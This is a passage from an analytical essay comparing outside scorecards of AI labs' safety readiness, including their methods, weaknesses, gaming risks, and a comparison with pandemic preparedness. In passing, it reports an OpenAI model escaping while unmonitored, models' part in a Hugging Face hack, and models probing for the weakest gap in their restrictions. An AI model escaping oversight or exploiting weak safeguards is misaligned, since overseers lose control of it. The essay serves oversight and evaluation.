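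Verification is another obstacle. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the strongest AI Assurance Level that Brundage and his co-authors propose, which The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* says would provide "treaty-grade" assurance.

### How outsiders grade the labs

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They graded against absolute standards and could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The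 institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results with equal weight.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades something narrower: what companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for something the framework does not mention to 100% for an exemplary provision. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

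| Lab | AI Safety Index, overall (July 2026) | Lowest area | SaferAI, overall (December 2025) | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+, existential safety | 34% | 21%, analysis |
| OpenAI | C | D+, existential safety | 33% | 28%, analysis |
| Google DeepMind | C | D, existential safety | 20% | 11%, governance |
| Meta | D+ | F, existential safety | 21% | 15%, governance |
| xAI | F | F, in three areas | 16% | 5%, treatment |

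Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, which is some evidence that they are measuring something real. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta because they grade different things. Stelling and colleagues grade the companies' frameworks, and they put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes concrete threat scenarios while Google's leaves more to discretion. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead because it also counts work such as testing and research. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

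Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

The index measures what companies publish better than it measures how safe they are. The institute admits that it cannot check companies' claims, that it may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A lab could therefore earn a good grade despite weak security and culture, the two things that concern Brundage most. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

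Safety culture is hard to grade, even for close observers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mowshowitz's *AI #190* called the labs' safety culture "broken" and one of the most important facts about the world. He may be right, but others could interpret the same events differently.

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company publishes models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, since a company that releases its weights can hardly stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But releasing weights does not excuse Mistral for lacking a published safety framework or for not answering the survey.

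The graders have views and ties of their own. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed its October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful lab might still refuse to sign. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

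The institute's grades had a small, unplanned test in July 2026. Its new edition put OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its use of outside testers. That same month, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face hack. The grade contained no warning of this, but the experts had urged OpenAI in their written advice to assess the risks of using models internally before wide internal use rather than after, which shows that specific criticism can be useful even when the score is misleading.

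### One weak part among strong ones

Both scorecards use averages, which can hide a dangerous weakness. The scores below are invented. A score of 100 means a safeguard fully meets the requirements of the lab's current models.

| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | 90 | 55 |
| Reporting by staff | 85 | 55 |
| Response to incidents | 80 | 55 |
| Governance | 85 | 55 |
| Security of model weights | 10 | 55 |
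| **Average** | 70 | 55 |
| **Geometric mean** | 55 | 55 |
| **Lowest score** | 10 | 55 |

The ranking of the two labs depends on how each lab's five scores are combined. Lab X is clearly better on the average, although almost any competent thief could steal its weights, and much worse on the lowest score. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, penalizes low scores more than the average does and puts the two labs level.

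The right rule for combining scores depends on how the harm would happen. For theft, and for a model that searches for gaps in its own restrictions, the lowest score is the best guide, because the thief or the model looks for the easiest way through. Suppose there are five ways to steal a lab's weights, four of which work 5% of the time and one of which works 90% of the time. A thief who has studied the lab will succeed 90% of the time, while one who chose a route at random would succeed at the average rate of 22%.

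Defences against misuse by customers often work differently, because an attacker has to get past every one of them. If a filter, an account check and a human reviewer each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, only 0.8% will get past all three. If the reviewer becomes careless and misses 90%, the combined figure rises to 3.6%. That is more than four times as high but still far below 90%, so rating the whole system by its lowest score would be too harsh. An average suits harms that add up, such as biased answers in one product and poor privacy in another, where better privacy offsets some of the damage.

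Ranking companies by their lowest score also changes the real rankings. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in SaferAI's ratings, 28% to 21%, and the two tie at D+ in the AI Safety Index. The two inequalities that express Brundage's distinction between being ready now and being on track require every kind of safeguard to be sufficient, so they already depend on the weakest one.

The drawback is that one mistaken score can then decide a company's whole result. Not every expert grades every area of the index, so that mistake could come from a single reviewer. A lab that improved everything except its weakest area would also get no credit, which is harsh if nobody yet knows how to do well in that area.

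### A preparedness index that met its test

No catastrophe caused by AI has yet shown which labs deserved their grades. The covid-19 pandemic did test countries' grades for public health readiness. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, covering prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and the general risk environment. The average score was about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

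COVID-19 began spreading within months. More than a million Americans died of it, while New Zealand kept deaths very low for the first two years. Researchers soon asked whether the index had predicted anything.

Early studies used the deaths that countries reported. In 2020, Haider and colleagues found that countries' scores on the Global Health Security index and the Joint External Evaluation were not correlated with how soon they detected their first COVID-19 case or with their deaths per million by 1 July. The share of the population aged 65 or over was a much better predictor of deaths. *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, published the same year by Aitken and colleagues, found that countries with better scores on the Global Health Security index reported more cases and deaths.

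Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because a well-prepared country is better at counting them. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to COVID-19, and one identifies 90% of these deaths while the other identifies 30%, they will report 900 and 300 deaths per million. The country with good laboratories will then look three times worse. Rich countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die once infected.

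Later studies tried to correct for both problems and still disagreed. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, an international research group, used estimated infections and adjusted for age in 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, but countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

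In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They compared each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) with the number expected from its age structure, and adjusted for income. Higher scores then went with fewer deaths. But the link disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization and The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had also worked on the index. Overall, the 2019 ranking was a poor guide to what happened, though it may have had a modest value that appears only after disputed corrections.

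AI labs that look hard for problems will find more of them, as countries with good laboratories did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents with their agents. A lab that never reads its agents' logs will have nothing to disclose, so a scorecard that only counted incidents would rate it above labs that check theirs.

The health index also measured plans and facilities, but not whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. Trust proved important, but reviewing preparedness plans does not measure it. SaferAI's ratings and much of the AI Safety Index also rest on published documents. For a lab, the nearest equivalent to trust is probably its safety culture, which the institute says its index may undervalue.

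Readiness for AI will be even harder to test. Researchers could compare well over a hundred countries and still disagreed, whereas there are perhaps five frontier labs. Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings either match the true order or have one pair of neighbours swapped. A random ranking would therefore do that well about 4% of the time, so only a nearly perfect result would be convincing. The test also assumes that each lab would suffer its own measurable disaster, but one disaster might end the comparison.

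The Global Health Security Index reported that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, and that judgement held up far better than its ranking of countries. Brundage's statement that no lab is ready is the same kind of claim. Because it doesn't compare labs, it is easier to defend than any claim about which lab is closest, but less useful to someone deciding which lab to trust.

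### Raising a score without becoming safer

A lab can raise its score by rewriting its framework. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. They find this encouraging because it shows that stronger commitments are feasible, and the clearest room for improvement is in governance, where other industries already have working practices. But a lawyer could copy most of those provisions in a few weeks without changing anything in the lab. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works or whether anyone follows it.

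xAI shows how much can happen between the text and the model. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also released the model without the document on evaluation results that its framework had promised. There may be an innocent explanation, but it is exactly what one would expect of a company that fits its standards to its product.

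Clauses that tie a lab's safeguards to those of its competitors let all the labs slowly become less careful together without any of them breaking a rule.

Graders can respond in two ways, and both have drawbacks. They can give less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises, as SaferAI does. But under California's law a lab can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so firm promises raise both its score and its risk of penalties, and a cautious legal department will prefer the lower score. Graders could also change their indicators often enough that companies cannot prepare for them, but the Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition because stable indicators let readers see whether a company is improving.

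Audits guard against gaming better because an auditor can check whether the process described on paper exists, but an audit cannot determine how good that process needs to be.

### Requirements nobody has worked out

In principle, a lab could decide how much risk it will accept and calculate what safeguards would keep the risk below that limit. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack. Without the model, one in 1,000 would succeed, and with it, one in 100. The model then adds nine successful attacks a year. If the lab will accept one extra attack every ten years, its safeguards have to defeat about 98.9% of attempts.

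How strong safeguards must be depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the model helps attackers. If it raises their success rate only to one in 500, it adds one attack a year, and safeguards that defeat 90% of attempts are enough. If it raises the rate to one in ten, safeguards must defeat 99.9%. Labs that agree on the acceptable risk could therefore set very different requirements.

Labs have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable either. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Most companies also scored close to zero on having a way to find risks of a kind they had not already considered. A scorecard can penalise these gaps, but a grader who doesn't know what is required can say only that one lab's safeguards seem more thorough than another's.

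In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which licensed auditors would judge whether a lab's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, as well as whether the lab followed its own framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* considered this part stronger than Illinois's law, which covers only whether a lab follows its framework. The draft would also give CAISI, which would license the auditors, $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. An auditor's judgement about adequacy would be better than a lab's own, because the auditor has less to gain from a low standard. It would still be a judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate for a capability that no one has had to contain before.

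### A wider meaning of preparedness

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought call for much more than Brundage's list. They argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face hard and sometimes irreversible decisions in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that no longer need their citizens' labour or loyalty, a race for resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. They also include opportunities that people could miss, such as much better collective decision-making.

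MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that humanity can leave some such problems to the advanced AI that creates them, but not all. Some decisions will have to be made before anyone has AI that is capable and trustworthy enough to help. Others concern who will control that AI, which may be settled before it can give advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preparing for AGI requires more than making AI systems do what people intend.

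Brundage's definition of readiness covers all of this, because it includes governing AI "beneficially" as well as safely. His list for the end of 2025 is much narrower. He explained why in the same essay, arguing that fundamental research should focus on the period after superhuman AI exists. He wanted no more of it on immediate steps such as security, because there was no time to produce "10,000 more papers" on them. By this division, MacAskill and Moorhouse are doing the research that he thinks is still worth doing. They would add that some of its results are needed before the period they describe begins.

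Readiness is harder to measure on the wider account. A lab's security spending is a definite number, even if it is secret, but it is hard to say what to count to find out whether a country is ready for digital minds, beyond whether any official has the job of thinking about them. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is a frank expert assessment made without such data. It reports several encouraging technical trends and judges that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. Its curves are made up, as the title acknowledges.

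### What partial measures are good for

An indicator can be useful without capturing the whole of readiness. Some safeguards are necessary at any plausible level of risk, so a lab that lacks one is not ready, whatever the full requirement turns out to be. For example, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July 2026, which was enough to show that the company was not ready for that model. Having such a safeguard proves much less, because a lab may monitor every model and still miss what matters.

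This asymmetry is a reason to prefer a few minimum conditions to an average of many scores. An outsider could ask whether a lab knows where every copy of its weights is, whether it monitors its most capable models during internal use, and whether employees can report a danger to someone the chief executive does not control. A "no" to any of these questions is informative, and a high score elsewhere should not cancel it.

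Comparing a company with its own past also avoids some of the difficulties of ranking companies that write in different styles, because the earlier version of a company's framework shows what it once thought it could promise. Stelling and colleagues kept their method fixed for this reason. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company explains each change.

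Better measures of capability would help with the other half of the comparison. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track and pace AI progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Calculating it takes little compute, but the result depends on which text the company uses, and it does not measure how dangerous a model is. It could still improve estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, which are needed to judge whether readiness is on track.

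Brundage has also scaled down his own aim. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he wrote that the best anyone could now hope for was to "80/20" the problem, removing 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort that an earlier start and slower progress would have allowed. He was not sure that even this was possible. The 80% figure can only be an ambition, because nobody knows the total risk and so nobody could tell whether a set of policies had removed 80% of it or 30%. People can check, however, whether Congress has passed a particular law or a lab has let auditors see its unreleased models.
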